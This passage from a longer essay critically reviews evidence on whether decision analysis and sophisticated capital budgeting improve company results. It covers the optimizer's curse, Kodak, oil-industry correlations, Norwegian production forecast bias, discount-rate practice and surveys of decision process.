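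At that rate, 86 analyses would produce a billion pounds of reported gains without improving any choices. A large total alone is therefore not evidence that the choices were better. The calculation is not an estimate of what happened at Kodak, where the analysts presumably faced options that differed in value.

Adding options makes the curse worse. With two equal options the apparent gain is £5.6m, and with thirty it is £20.4m. Decision analysts rightly urge their clients to think of more options, but adding options raises the reported gain even when the new ones are no better than the old.

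When the options really differ, analysis can add value and still overstate how much. Suppose the company would otherwise have taken the worse of two options, worth £10m less than the other, and the estimates have the same errors as before. Choosing the option with the higher estimate picks the better one 76 percent of the time, so the average gain is £7.6m, but the analyst will report an average of £12m.

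The exaggeration shrinks as the gaps between options grow, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaces figures affected by an error in their simulation. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 first reported. At two standard deviations apart, it is 0.21 rather than 0.05, and the best option has the highest estimate 92 percent of the time.

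Errors that all the options share do less harm. If the analyst's oil price forecast inflates the value of every option equally, the error cancels out when one option's value is subtracted from another's. In the example with five equal options, the apparent gain falls to £5.8m if shared errors account for three-quarters of the error variance.

### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value instead of as the value itself. Before seeing the estimates, the analyst writes down a prior, which is a probability distribution for what options of this kind are truly worth. Say that it is normal, with mean *m* and standard deviation *τ*, and that the estimate's error has standard deviation *σ*. Bayes' theorem then gives the corrected value:

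corrected value = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (V − m)

Correcting the estimates with a prior pulls them all towards the mean, and pulls the least reliable ones furthest. The company then chooses the option with the highest corrected value. If the prior and the assumed error sizes are right, each corrected value is the option's expected true value given all the estimates, so on average the chosen option is worth as much as its corrected value.

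The correction can also change which project a company should choose. Suppose that projects of this kind are worth £10m on average, with a standard deviation of £10m. A novel project is estimated at £30m, with a standard error of £20m, and a familiar one at £24m, with a standard error of £5m. The corrected values are £14m for the novel project and £21.2m for the familiar one, so the company should prefer the familiar one. When all the estimates are equally reliable and share the same prior, the correction reduces the claimed gain but doesn't change the ranking.

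The weak point of the formula is the prior, because a wrong one leaves some of the bias in place (*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, 2019). If the analyst of the five equal options believes that their true values vary with a standard deviation of £10m, the formula removes only half the error, and the winner is still overestimated by £5.8m. Smith and Winkler therefore also propose a hierarchical model, in which the analyst estimates the mean and spread of the true values from the estimates themselves. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who published a parallel paper a year after theirs, recalls in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that both papers used this kind of model.

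A company can base the prior on records of what its past projects earned. If it has no such records, it has to rely on judgment again, often that of the people who made the original estimates.

### What Kodak's decline shows

Kodak went bankrupt in 2012, thirteen years after the period in which decision analysis had supposedly earned it a billion dollars. Judging the method by the bankruptcy would be outcome bias, just as it would be to judge a single decision by its result.

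Kodak built the first digital camera in 1975, and MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* rejects as a mischaracterization the familiar story that its managers failed to see digital photography coming. Vinokurova (2023), in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, follows the company's decisions from the 1960s to its bankruptcy. Another version of the study, *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey*, concludes that managers anticipated the change and invested in a broad range of alternatives, and it stresses the roles of uncertainty, adjustment costs and luck. The estimate of a billion dollars over ten years comes to only $100m a year, so it could be entirely correct and Kodak could still have failed.

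The decline casts more doubt on the estimate than on the method. Any analysis from the 1990s that counted on film sales after 2000 probably overvalued the projects that depended on them. The estimated gain from the analysis, however, could be too high or too low. If the analysis steered money towards film, its real contribution may have been negative, and if it steered money away, its contribution may have been larger than estimated. Finding out would require comparing the forecasts for individual projects with what happened.

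### Clarity and agreement

Many practitioners would say that these sums don't capture the main benefits of decision analysis. Clemen and Kwit add that decision analysis at Kodak encouraged careful thought about strategies and a better understanding of risk. Krumm and Rolle emphasize plans that Du Pont's businesses could "enthusiastically support", and Skaf says his client's new system reduced the time spent debating strategy. If such benefits are real and the analyst left them out, a figure like Kodak's could be too low.

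The California platforms are the best example in support of this view. The question was bitterly controversial at first, but almost all the stakeholders, including oil companies and environmentalists, ended up supporting the same solution. They could put their own assumptions into the model and see the results. Legislators then passed the law almost unanimously, which is evidence of the agreement independent of the analysts' account. Nobody knows, however, whether ordinary negotiation would also have produced that agreement.

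But an organization can't simply add these benefits to the total. If clearer thinking leads to a better choice, the value of that choice already includes the benefit of thinking clearly. Agreement has separate value when it stops people from obstructing a plan or saves months of argument. A company could measure both effects by comparing similar projects. Confidence is harder to count as a benefit, because managers who become more confident in a bad plan are worse off.

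## Decision analysis and company performance in oil and gas

Analysts who estimate the value of their own work have to guess what their company would have done without them. Comparing companies that use a lot of decision analysis with companies that use little avoids this guess, provided the two groups are otherwise similar. Oil and gas suits this comparison because the industry adopted decision analysis early and its companies differ widely in how much they use it.

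### Twenty companies ranked

Macmillan made the comparison in her thesis, where she tried to answer Clemen. She interviewed staff at 27 of the 31 companies that operated in the British oil and gas industry in March 1998, and scored 20 companies on their use of 14 techniques, from discounted cash flow to portfolio theory and utility. A company generally got two points for a technique it used routinely, one for partial use and none for no use. Scores ranged from 3 to 17 out of a possible 28. Fourteen of the 20 companies routinely calculated expected monetary values (EMVs) with decision trees, but none used Monte Carlo simulation for the economics of fields already in production.

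Macmillan then ranked the companies by their use of the techniques and by seven measures of performance. To compare two rankings she used Spearman's rank correlation, where *d* is the difference between a company's two ranks and *n* is the number of companies:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

The result, ρ, is 1 if both rankings put the companies in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near zero if they are unrelated. For one measure, a broker's ranking of nine companies, the squared differences in rank add up to 48, so ρ is 1 − 288/720, or 0.60.

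| Measure of performance | Correlation with use | Companies | Significant at 5 percent (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved reserves | 0.70 | 14 | Yes |
| Value of UK asset base | 0.66 | 16 | Yes |
| Broker's ranking | 0.60 | 9 | Yes |
| Market value | 0.54 | 13 | Yes |
| Number of employees | 0.38 | 17 | No |
| Price-earnings ratio | 0.30 | 13 | No |
| Return on equity | 0.25 | 17 | No |

The asset values are the consultancy Wood Mackenzie's estimates of what each company's British reserves and exploration holdings were worth. The broker, Prudential Securities, ranked the major oil companies in 2000 on nine variables, including cash flow and the cost of finding and developing oil.

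Macmillan concluded that companies using more sophisticated decision analysis tend to perform better. She accepted that a correlation could not show whether the analysis or the success came first. But in her closing chapter she claimed to have demonstrated that the approach "contributes positively" to performance, which is more than her data can support.

### Is it just size?

Three of the four significant correlations are with totals that grow with company size. Macmillan herself uses proved reserves and market value as indicators of size. A large company can afford specialists, software and training, so it would probably score higher on her list even if the techniques didn't improve its performance. Return on equity and the price-earnings ratio, which don't automatically rise with size, have the weakest correlations.

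Size may be only part of the explanation, since the number of employees correlates with the use of decision analysis at only 0.38. But the number of employees is a crude measure of size here, because it includes people who work in refining and marketing.

Macmillan's main reply is that the broker's ranking is independent of size, because it uses financial measures on which small and large companies can be compared. Her own rankings allow a check. For the eight companies that appear in both lists, the broker's ranking has a correlation of 0.52 with proved reserves, so it is probably not independent of size. The more useful test is whether the link with decision analysis survives once size is held constant. If *a* is the correlation between use and the broker's ranking, *b* between use and reserves, and *c* between the broker's ranking and reserves, then the partial correlation is

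(a − bc) / √[(1 − b²)(1 − c²)]

Among those eight companies, *a* is 0.71, *b* is 0.43 and *c* is 0.52, which gives a partial correlation of 0.64. Holding reserves constant therefore reduces the correlation only slightly. This supports Macmillan, although with eight companies the result is not statistically significant.

Small samples weaken all these results. Rough 95 percent confidence intervals run from −0.1 to 0.9 for the correlation with the broker's ranking and from −0.3 to 0.7 for the correlation with return on equity, so the data are compatible with either no relationship or a strong one. Macmillan also used one-sided tests, which look only for a positive correlation. In two-sided tests, the correlations with market value and the broker's ranking would not be significant at the 5 percent level. The correlations with reserves and asset value would remain clearly significant, but they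 are also the easiest to explain by company size.

### Do returns lag behind decisions?

Macmillan expected the weak correlation with return on equity. Oil investments can take 15 years to pay back, so the 1998 returns came largely from decisions companies made before they routinely used decision analysis. She therefore gave more weight to reserves and asset values, which she thought reflected recent exploration.

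Returns do lag behind decisions, but this delay doesn't distinguish the measures as clearly as Macmillan's argument requires. A company's proved reserves can include fields that it found decades earlier. The price-earnings ratio, as she notes, depends on what investors expect a company to earn in future, so a delay in returns is a poor explanation for its weak correlation. If her argument is right, the companies with high scores in 1998 should have earned better returns in the following decade. That can be tested, but in 2000 she could only recommend that later researchers follow companies over time.

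That design would also help with reverse causation. A company that strikes oil can afford more analysts, and Macmillan concedes that success may come before the use of decision analysis. She considered an experiment that would assign some companies to use the techniques and others not to, but dismissed it because no competitor would agree to go without them.

The scores are a further weakness. They measure use, the least informative of the five links between a method and its benefit. A company gets as many points for agreeing on definitions of risk and uncertainty as for routinely calculating expected monetary values. Fourteen of the 20 companies tied with at least one other, and Macmillan broke the ties with interview material she did not have for every company. One of the top five users had the second-lowest return on equity among the 17 companies with data, and the second-lowest market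 value among 13.

Her study is therefore weak evidence that decision analysis improves performance. All seven correlations are positive, so the study is better evidence against the view that elaborate analysis is a burden successful companies do without.

### What people in the industry thought

Bickel and Bratvold surveyed 494 oil and gas professionals for *From Uncertainty Quantification to Decision Making in the Oil and Gas Industry* (2008). They asked whether the industry had become better at quantifying uncertainty over the previous five years, and whether this had led to better decisions. The answer to the first question was an unequivocal yes, and to the second a "qualified 'no'".

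Bickel and Bratvold blame the belief that good decisions just require more information. A company that believes this will keep refining its probability distributions without asking whether any result could change its decision.

Opinions are a poor measure of decision quality, partly because people judge decisions by their results. But professionals who had spent five years learning to model uncertainty had some reason to believe that the effort had been worthwhile, so their doubts are stronger evidence than praise would have been. Five years later, in lecture slides that drew on his courses and consulting for oil companies, Bratvold (2013) still wrote that decision-making ability did not appear to be increasing along with the quantification of uncertainty.

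### Norwegian forecasts compared with production

The professionals may have overrated even the quantification. Norway's government requires oil companies to report low, mean and high forecasts of each field's production. These forecasts are confidential, but Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues (2020), in *Production Forecasting*, got access to the ones companies had made when they committed to developing a field, and compared them with the public figures for what the fields produced.

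Of the 85 fields approved between 1995 and 2017, 56 had usable data on oil. Bratvold and colleagues concentrated on the first four years of production, because early oil matters most to a project's net present value and because companies often invest more in a field later, which makes the original forecast a poor comparison. They also shifted each forecast so that its first year matched the first year of actual production. Otherwise the delays, which averaged 202 days, would have made the production forecasts look worse than they were. The main test used only 32 fields, because the rest had missing or unusable ranges.

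| First four years of production | Fields expected if well calibrated | Actual fields |
|---|---|---|
| Below the P10 | 3 | 19 |
| Between the P10 and P90 | 26 | 10 |
| Above the P90 | 3 | 3 |
| Below the median forecast | 16 | 27 |

The high estimates were about right, and almost all the errors were at the low end. Around 30 percent of the fields produced less than half of their mean forecast. If each field had an even chance of beating its median forecast, independently of the others, the probability of 27 or more of the 32 falling short would be about 1 in 18,000. Some fields shared an operator, so they were not fully independent, but chance alone is not a plausible explanation for the shortfalls.

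Bratvold and colleagues argue that errors caused by bad luck would average out near zero, so the one-sided errors mean that forecasters either were honestly mistaken about the risks, through optimism and overconfidence, or deliberately misled those who approved the projects. This leaves out the optimizer's curse. Companies are more likely to approve fields whose forecasts are too high, so forecasts for the approved fields would look optimistic even if forecasts for all candidate fields were unbiased. This effect probably explains only part of the shortfall, because Petutschnig (2019), in *An analysis of the petroleum industry's inability to deliver on early production forecasts*, cites work by Begg and Bratvold that found it was small compared with other biases in the industry.

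### How reliable is the Norwegian test?

The finding that only 10 fields fell inside the range depends on treating the low and high estimates as a P10 and P90. Some companies may not have meant them that way, because early government guidelines did not say which probabilities the estimates should represent. Bratvold and colleagues also suspect that many forecasters worked out a single most likely case and derived the low and high figures from it, without a proper simulation.

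Their method of adding up the years probably made the companies look more overconfident than they were. As Petutschnig explains in his thesis on the same data, it treats each year's forecast as independent of the others. But a reservoir that disappoints in its first year will probably disappoint in its second. If the forecast for each of four years has a standard deviation of *s*, the standard deviation of the total is 2*s* when the years are independent and 4*s* when they are perfectly correlated. Assuming independence could therefore make the four-year range as little as half the width it should be.

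*Debiasing probabilistic oil production forecasts* (Nesvold and Bratvold, 2022), a larger study, avoids most of this problem. It covered 71 fields and used the companies' own forecasts of cumulative production wherever they existed. After four years, production was within the P10–P90 range for about half of the fields, compared with 31 percent in the earlier study. It was below the P10 for about 40 percent of fields and below the mean forecast for almost 70 percent. Even by these better estimates, the forecasts were badly calibrated.

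Nesvold and Bratvold compared the numbers that companies gave the government for a dozen fields with the numbers the companies used themselves, and found them almost identical.

### No sign of learning

Companies' methods became much more sophisticated over this period. Bratvold and colleagues counted seven times as many papers on probabilistic production forecasting published in 2017 as in 1995. Statoil, the largest operator in Norway, required a thorough uncertainty analysis before each investment decision. If these methods had improved the forecasts, the shortfalls should have shrunk.

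Production shortfalls did shrink for a while. A smoothed average of the difference between production and forecast rose from −51 percent for fields approved in 1996 to +7 percent for those approved in 2008, then fell back to −51 percent for those approved in 2017. The last part of this decline is doubtful because the fields approved in 2015, 2016 and 2017 had at most three, two and one years of production, and shortfalls are usually worst at the start. But Nesvold and Bratvold, who had more recent data, compared only fields with four years of production and also found that the shortfall had grown over time.

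This comparison over time has no control group, so it can't show how the forecasts would have changed if companies had kept their older methods. Neither study separates companies that ran full simulations from those that did not. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that more sophisticated modelling alone is enough to produce accurate forecasts. Haseldonckx (2022), speaking for the industry in seminar slides, agreed that "we haven't gotten any better!"

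### Correcting forecasts with past results

Weather forecasters improve by comparing their forecasts with what happened. Nesvold and Bratvold tested whether oil companies could do the same, using three methods.

The simplest is a reference class forecast, for which they used the production histories of 19 abandoned Norwegian fields. They rescaled every history to the same length and total production, then averaged them, giving more weight to fields close in size to the new one. The result is a typical curve of how production rises and declines. They stretched it to the new field's expected lifetime and scaled it to the total volume of oil the company expected to recover. For the P10 and P90, they multiplied this forecast by 0.4 and 1.6.

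The other two methods adjust the company's own forecast. Suppose a company forecasts that a field will produce a mean of 10 million cubic metres of oil over four years, with a P10 of 6 million and a P90 of 14 million. One method multiplies the mean by three factors to get a new P10, mean and P90. The other multiplies each of the three figures by its own factor.

| Four-year forecast (million cubic metres) | P10 | Mean | P90 |
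|---|---|---|---|
| Company's forecast | 6.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| Corrected from the mean alone | 3.1 | 7.9 | 11.3 |
| Corrected from all three figures | 2.5 | 7.9 | 13.9 |

Nesvold and Bratvold calculated the factors from nine-tenths of the fields, tested them on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every field had been used for testing. Both corrections removed nearly all the bias. The reference class forecast did almost as well, and all three methods clearly beat the companies' own forecasts.

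Nesvold and Bratvold call the reference class forecast a "zero-skill" method, but this slightly understates the contribution of the companies' experts, because the method relies on the company's estimate of the field's total yield and mainly corrects the forecast of how fast the oil will be produced. The experts' ranges, which are what a probabilistic analysis adds to a single estimate, were almost useless. A correction that started from all three figures did no better than one that started from the mean alone. If companies derived their ranges from a single case by rule of thumb, this result is evidence against that practice, not against simulation done properly.

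Because a company can learn only from earlier fields, Nesvold and Bratvold also calculated the factors from fields that began production between 1995 and 2013 and applied them to later ones. The correction worked less well in this test. The corrected ranges were much more realistic than the originals, but production still fell well short of the corrected means because the newer forecasts were even more optimistic than the old. A company that adopted such a correction would have to keep updating it and stop its project teams from raising their forecasts in anticipation.

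Equinor, formerly Statoil, paid for the research. As the country's largest operator, it had little to gain from these results, so its funding is not much reason to doubt them.

### Why the forecasts are too high

Nesvold and Bratvold (2022), in *Field Features Do Not Explain Greenfield Production Forecasting Bias*, tried to predict the production shortfalls at the same 71 fields from 16 features, including size, water depth, reservoir complexity, the number of appraisal wells and the oil price before the decision. They tried several machine learning methods, and none did better than assuming the average shortfall for every field. Engineers often blame a disappointing field on its geology, but these results don't support that explanation or suggest that companies could correct only the forecasts for difficult fields.

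Reservoir quality was the one possible exception when they tested each feature separately. But the government updates its descriptions of reservoirs as production goes on, so it may describe a reservoir as poor because the field fell short. With about 70 fields, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. Nandurdikar and Wallace had earlier linked shortfalls to the type of oil and the approach to appraisal, but they didn't test the links on fresh data. They had also asked project teams to rate their own forecasts. The teams rated three-quarters of the forecasts good or excellent, and the fields with those forecasts fell short by as much as the others.

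Nesvold and Bratvold infer that the causes are psychological and political. They may be right, but they had no data on incentives or on how the forecasters worked. The most direct evidence of deliberate exaggeration comes from the 2020 study, in which forecasts were more optimistic after periods of low oil prices, when a project needs a higher forecast to win approval. With a lag of three years, the oil price accounted for 57 percent of the variation in the average shortfall. This is weaker evidence than the 57 percent suggests, because Bratvold and colleagues compared the price with a smoothed curve, which makes neighbouring years look alike, and tried four lags, the longest of which fitted best. In the later study, the oil price in the two years before the decision did not help to predict the shortfall.

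### Would better forecasts have changed the decisions?

Nesvold and Bratvold discounted each year's oil at 8.5 percent and found that fields delivered on average 31 percent less than forecast over the first four years, or 24 percent less if delays are left out. Bratvold and colleagues cite an estimate that cost overruns, delays and low production together cost Norwegian projects $57bn between 1995 and 2017. That figure is the gap between what companies forecast and what they got, not what they would have gained from accurate forecasts, since a better forecast does not increase the amount of oil in a field.

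A better forecast has value only if it leads to a different choice. Suppose a field costs £700m to develop and the company expects revenue with a present value of £1,000m. If the revenue turns out to be worth 24 percent less, the project still makes £60m and the company should go ahead. If the field costs £800m, the same correction turns an expected gain of £200m into a loss of £40m, and the company should stop or redesign the project. The forecast's range matters as well as its average, because companies use the forecast to size pipes and processing equipment, and that equipment limits how much an unusually good field can produce.

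Nesvold and Bratvold think companies with unbiased forecasts would probably have developed different fields or developed the same fields differently. Counting the decisions that would have changed requires each company's cost estimates and oil price assumptions at the time, which the government's data do not include.

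## Capital budgeting methods, decision processes and company results

Macmillan compared 20 companies in a single industry. Since the 1960s, accounting and finance researchers have tested a similar idea across many industries by studying capital budgeting, the way a company chooses its long-term investments. They hypothesize that companies that use discounted cash flow and formal risk analysis earn more than companies that rely on the payback period or other rules of thumb.

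Companies that use the payback method prefer the project that returns its cost soonest. Suppose one machine costs £10m and returns £5m a year for two years and £1m in the third. Another also costs £10m but returns £3m a year for eight years. The first pays back in two years and the second in a little over three, so a company using payback would choose the first. At a discount rate of 10 percent, however, the first has a net present value (NPV) of −£0.6m and the second £6.0m. The accounting rate of return, another simple method, divides a project's average yearly profit by the money invested and also ignores when the money arrives. Textbooks call these methods naive, and NPV and its relatives sophisticated. If choices like the one between these machines are common, companies that rely on payback should do worse than those that use NPV.

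### Comparisons between companies

In 1973 Klammer reported no consistent association between companies' performance and their capital budgeting techniques, even though more and more companies were adopting sophisticated ones. He suggested that marketing, product development, labor relations, and executive recruitment and training might affect profits more.

Other researchers mostly got the same answer. *Capital Budgeting Sophistication and Performance*, a 2002 master's thesis from Gothenburg by Axelsson, Jakovicka and Kheddache, reviews six studies from 1966 to 2001, five of American companies and one, by Richard Pike, of British companies. Five of the six found a negative relationship between sophistication and performance, though most of these relationships were not statistically significant. This doesn't show that the methods do harm, because if they made no difference, at least five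 of six independent studies would still come out negative about 11 percent of the time.

The exception was a 1982 study by Kim, which found a significant positive relationship. According to Axelsson and colleagues, Kim's regression had only one explanatory variable, so the result could reflect company size or industry. The latest of the six studies, by Farragher, Kleiman and Sahu in 2001, controlled for other variables and defined sophistication in more detail, covering the whole investment process rather than only the final formula, but still found no benefit. Axelsson and colleagues then tried several definitions on Swedish companies and got mostly negative, insignificant results, though limited data allowed only a partial test.

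Some results are more favourable. Chadwell-Hatfield, Goitein and colleagues found mixed support for the textbook view among 118 American manufacturers (*Financial Criteria, Capital Budgeting Techniques, And Risk Analysis Of Manufacturing Firms*). *Sophisticated capital budgeting decisions for financial performance and risk management* reports that the methods significantly improve financial performance, though they do less to protect companies from running short of cash. These positive results are open to the same doubt about cause and effect as Macmillan's correlations.

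Pike's later British surveys measured success by executives' own ratings of how effective their investment decisions were, and he returned to the question in *Do Sophisticated Capital Budgeting Approaches Improve Investment Decision-Making Effectiveness?* (1989). Such ratings can diverge from results, because executives who have introduced a new system have reasons to think well of it whether or not it earns anything. Klammer had found no consistent association between sophisticated techniques and performance, yet *The Continuing Increase in the Use of Sophisticated Capital Budgeting Techniques* (Klammer and Walker, 1984) reported that executives' satisfaction had risen substantially as their companies adopted them.

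### Companies that changed their method

A researcher can avoid some of these problems by following companies that switch from naive to sophisticated methods. Haka, Gordon and Pinches (1985), in *Sophisticated Capital Budgeting Selection Techniques and Firm Performance*, compared the stock market returns of such companies with those of a control group that kept its naive methods. The logic of the comparison is

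effect = (adopters − controls, after the change) − (adopters − controls, before the change)

The subtraction removes any lasting difference between the two groups, such as better management in one, and any event that affects both equally, such as a recession. After allowing for risk, industry and size, Haka and colleagues concluded that adopting the sophisticated methods does not by itself lead to better performance.

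This is the best design of the group, but stock returns are so noisy that it could easily miss a worthwhile gain. If a company invests a tenth of its market value each year, and better choices add value equal to 5 percent of the money invested, its shareholders gain an extra 0.5 percentage points a year. The difference in return between two matched companies might have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points a year. With 30 pairs of companies and five years of data on each side of the change, a researcher could reliably detect only an improvement of about 10 points a year. A null result in a study of that size would rule out a very large improvement, but not a smaller one that would still easily cover the analysts' salaries.

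Investors must also notice the improvement before it can affect the share price. Companies rarely announce changes in how they evaluate projects, so the price may rise only gradually, as the projects pay off.

### Why companies with better methods might not look better

Haka and colleagues suggest that companies may adopt sophisticated methods when they are in trouble, as one of many measures to save themselves. Comparisons between companies would then make the methods look worse than they are. Suppose the methods add 1 percentage point to a company's return on capital, while being in trouble subtracts 4. If half the adopters are in trouble but only a quarter of the others are, the two groups earn the same average return, and the methods appear to have no effect. Comparing a company's returns before and after adoption solves this problem only if the trouble stays the same. If the trouble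 deepens, it hides the gain, and if the company would have recovered anyway, the comparison overstates the new method's benefit.

A company may also say it uses a method that it hardly uses. For *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance: More Evidence* (Capon, Farley and Hulbert, 1994), interviewers asked 113 large American manufacturers whether they regularly developed a formal corporate plan. Seventy said yes and 43 said no, and the two groups earned similar returns on capital. But the interviewers had also collected more than 500 details about how each company planned. Raters who studied those details decided that several of the 70 did not really do corporate planning.

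Mislabelling of this kind shrinks any measured effect. Suppose a method raises returns by 2 percentage points, but only 60 percent of the companies that claim to use it actually do, and 20 percent of those that don't claim to use it do too. The difference between the groups will be only 0.8 points, and a researcher will need about six times as many companies to detect it as with accurate labels.

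Even a company that calculates the NPV of every project depends on figures from people who want their projects approved. A £10m project that returns £1.5m a year for ten years has an NPV of −£0.8m at a 10 percent discount rate, but a manager can make it slightly positive by raising the forecast returns by 9 percent. According to *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*, a survey of chief financial officers, senior managers use layers of approval, reporting requirements and pay schemes to restrain opportunism by division heads. They also rely heavily on non-financial information when allocating money, such as their opinion of a division head's ability. In such a company, the decision may depend less on the NPV than the company's formal procedures suggest.

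Finally, a method has to suit the company. Axelsson and colleagues review work that mentions management style, organizational structure and the reward system as factors. If a company pays bonuses on this year's profit, its managers have little reason to propose the machine with the higher NPV, because they might change jobs before it pays back.

### Using the wrong discount rate

A company can apply discounted cash flow faithfully and still misjudge its projects. Most start from the weighted average cost of capital (WACC), the average return that their shareholders and lenders require:

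WACC = (equity share × required return on equity) + (debt share × interest rate after tax)

In the standard model, the required return on equity rises with beta, which measures how strongly an investment's value moves with the stock market. A company that owns both a water utility and a chip maker therefore needs a higher discount rate for the chip maker's projects, but most companies use a single rate for all projects.

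Krüger, Landier and Thesmar (2015), in *The WACC Fallacy*, measured the cost of using one discount rate for every division. A project that pays $1 a year forever is worth $10 at a discount rate of 10 percent and $12.50 at 8 percent, so a company that uses 8 percent when it should use 10 overvalues the project by 25 percent. Conglomerates that apply their main business's rate to every division can therefore be expected to invest too much in divisions riskier than the main business and too little in safer ones. Krüger and colleagues found this pattern in a large sample of divisions, after allowing for other influences on investment such as growth opportunities. The pattern was weaker where the mistake would cost more, for example where the division was large or the chief executive owned many of the company's shares.

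They then looked at companies that bought a business in another industry. When the target was riskier than the buyer, the buyer's shares did worse on the announcement, by about 0.8 percent of its market value. That is an average of $16m per deal, or 8 percent of the purchase price. The share price reaction to an announcement reflects only investors' first opinion of a deal, and companies that buy riskier businesses may make other mistakes too.

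The result for divisions is the more informative one because it is evidence for a link that the correlation studies did not examine. Companies' investment follows the errors in their discount rates, which would not happen if they calculated NPVs only for show. The calculations therefore appear to affect where the money goes, and a bad input can make them harmful.

Companies are also slow to change their discount rates. In *Corporate Discount Rates*, Gormsen and Huber (2025) collected the rates of about 2,500 large companies in 20 countries from managers' conference calls with analysts. In theory, a company's discount rate should rise and fall one for one with its cost of capital. On average, discount rates did not respond at all over periods shorter than two years, and over three to four years they rose by only 0.25 points for each 1-point rise in the company's own estimate of its cost of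 capital. Gormsen and Huber's research summary, *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (2025), reports that most companies revise that estimate every year but their discount rate less than once in five years, so ignorance of the cost of capital doesn't explain the slow response.

Companies use discount rates that are on average about 3 percentage points higher than their cost of capital, and this reduces investment. When the gap widened by 1 point, a company's investment rate over the next year was 0.8 points lower. For example, a company with a cost of capital of 8 percent that uses a discount rate of 11 percent would refuse to pay £10m for a project that returns £1m a year for ever, because it would value the project at £9.1m instead of £12.5m.

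Whether that is a mistake depends on how accurate the forecasts are. At 11 percent, the company accepts the project only if its managers forecast at least £1.1m a year, while at 8 percent they need to forecast only £0.8m. If projects typically deliver 27 percent less than managers forecast, a project forecast to earn £1.1m will earn about £0.8m, and the high rate offsets the optimism. Norwegian oil fields fell short of their forecasts by about that much in their first four years. Many managers gave analysts a similar reason for keeping the rate stable, which was that it protects investors from executives who want to expand for the sake of it. But a high rate is a crude correction, because it reduces the value of income in the distant future most, whether or not those are the forecasts that managers inflate.

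Gormsen and Huber also found that companies with higher discount rates reported higher returns on their projects. A company that accepts only its best projects will have a high average return but miss other projects worth having, so this finding does not show that high rates are wise. The same point casts doubt on some of the earlier tests. Suppose a company has £100m invested at a return of 20 percent and its capital costs 8 percent. Investing another £100m at 12 percent would pass an NPV test and leave its owners £4m a year better off, but it would cut the company's average return to 16 percent. In a study that measured performance by return on capital, this would count as a decline. That could help explain why so many of the relationships in the review were slightly negative.

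### Studies of single decisions

A company's returns reflect hundreds of decisions as well as everything else that happens to it. Management researchers have therefore also compared individual decisions to see whether the ones managers made more carefully turned out better.

Dean and Sharfman (1996), in *Does decision process matter*, followed 52 strategic decisions in 24 companies. They measured procedural rationality, which is how far managers gathered relevant information and relied on analysing it, and political behaviour, such as hiding information or bargaining behind the scenes. Decisions with more procedural rationality succeeded more often, and those with more political behaviour succeeded less often, after allowing for how favourable the business environment was and how well the company carried out the decision. Because the study followed decisions over time, hindsight had less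 chance to distort the accounts than in a survey about decisions long past. But with a sample this small, a researcher can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.4 or more, so a significant result will tend to overstate the true effect.

Walter, Kellermanns and Lechner (2012) studied 103 alliances between high-technology companies and also found that procedural rationality matters. They collected their data at a single point in time, which makes it harder to tell whether careful decisions improved the alliances or managers in successful alliances remembered their decisions as more careful than they were.

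Procedural rationality is also broader than decision analysis. A manager who reads every market report and argues through the options scores well without writing down any probabilities. The studies are therefore better evidence for careful thinking in general than for any particular method.

In *Surprising but true* (1999), Paul Nutt drew on a much larger set of cases, 356 decisions in medium to large organizations in the United States and Canada, and concluded that half had failed. He blamed managers who imposed a solution, cut short the search for alternatives and used their power to push plans through. Managers were more likely to succeed if they explained the need for action, set objectives, searched widely and involved key people. They used the tactics that tended to fail in two-thirds of the decisions.

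A failure rate of one half does not show that the decisions were bad, since a well can be worth drilling and still turn out dry. The comparison between tactics is more useful, but managers choose their tactics to fit the situation. According to Ohio State University, where Nutt taught, managers who ordered people to accept a decision succeeded in no more than 38 percent of cases. Managers may give orders mainly when they expect resistance, and such decisions would often fail whatever the tactic. The measure of success also depends heavily on whether people adopted the decision, and an organization can fully adopt a bad plan.

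Similar selection affects how much analysis people do. *Between "Paralysis by Analysis" and "Extinction by Instinct"*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, found that people produce more analysis when they disagree or are uncertain, and that the analysis sometimes has little effect on the decision. Hard decisions seem to attract more analysis, which can make analysis look less useful than it is.

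### A survey that rated process above analysis

The best-known figures on this question come from the consulting firm McKinsey. In *The case for behavioral strategy*, Lovallo and Sibony (2010) asked managers how far they had applied 17 practices in 1,048 major decisions from the previous five years, such as acquisitions, new products and large capital projects. Eight practices concerned the quantity and detail of the analysis, such as building a detailed financial model or testing its sensitivity. The other nine concerned the process, such as discussing the main uncertainties openly or hearing views that contradicted the senior leader's.

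In a regression on the managers' ratings of the results, process accounted for 53 percent of the explained differences, analysis for 8 percent, and the company and its industry for 39 percent. Lovallo and Sibony concluded that process mattered more than analysis "by a factor of six".

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their other main result. Among the 673 decisions with data on return on investment, the 25% with the best process returned 6.9 percentage points more than the 25% with the worst. The corresponding gap for analysis was 5.3 points, so by this measure process was only 1.3 times as important as analysis.

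Both results can be true because careful managers tend to do well on both process and analysis. When companies in the top and bottom quarters for one practice are compared, the gap also includes some of the effect of the other, while a regression is meant to separate the two effects. If the shares in the regression are proportional to the squares of the standardized coefficients, a correlation of about 0.54 between the process and analysis scores would be enough to reconcile a sixfold difference in shares with gaps of 6.9 and 5.3 points. When two scores are that closely correlated, small errors in measuring either can greatly change the share attributed to each.

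Hindsight is a more serious problem, because the managers knew how their decisions had turned out before they answered any questions. Each manager chose a decision, described how they had made it and rated the result on revenue, profitability, market share and productivity. People who are pleased with a result tend to remember the process fondly. Lovallo and Sibony tried to limit this halo effect by having each manager list several decisions before choosing one, and by leaving the questions about performance until the end.

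The halo effect may also have made process look more important than analysis in the survey, even if the two contributed equally. A manager can usually remember whether the team built a financial model, and there may be a file that confirms it. Whether people discussed the uncertainties openly is more subjective, and a success five years later can easily make the discussion seem more open than it was.

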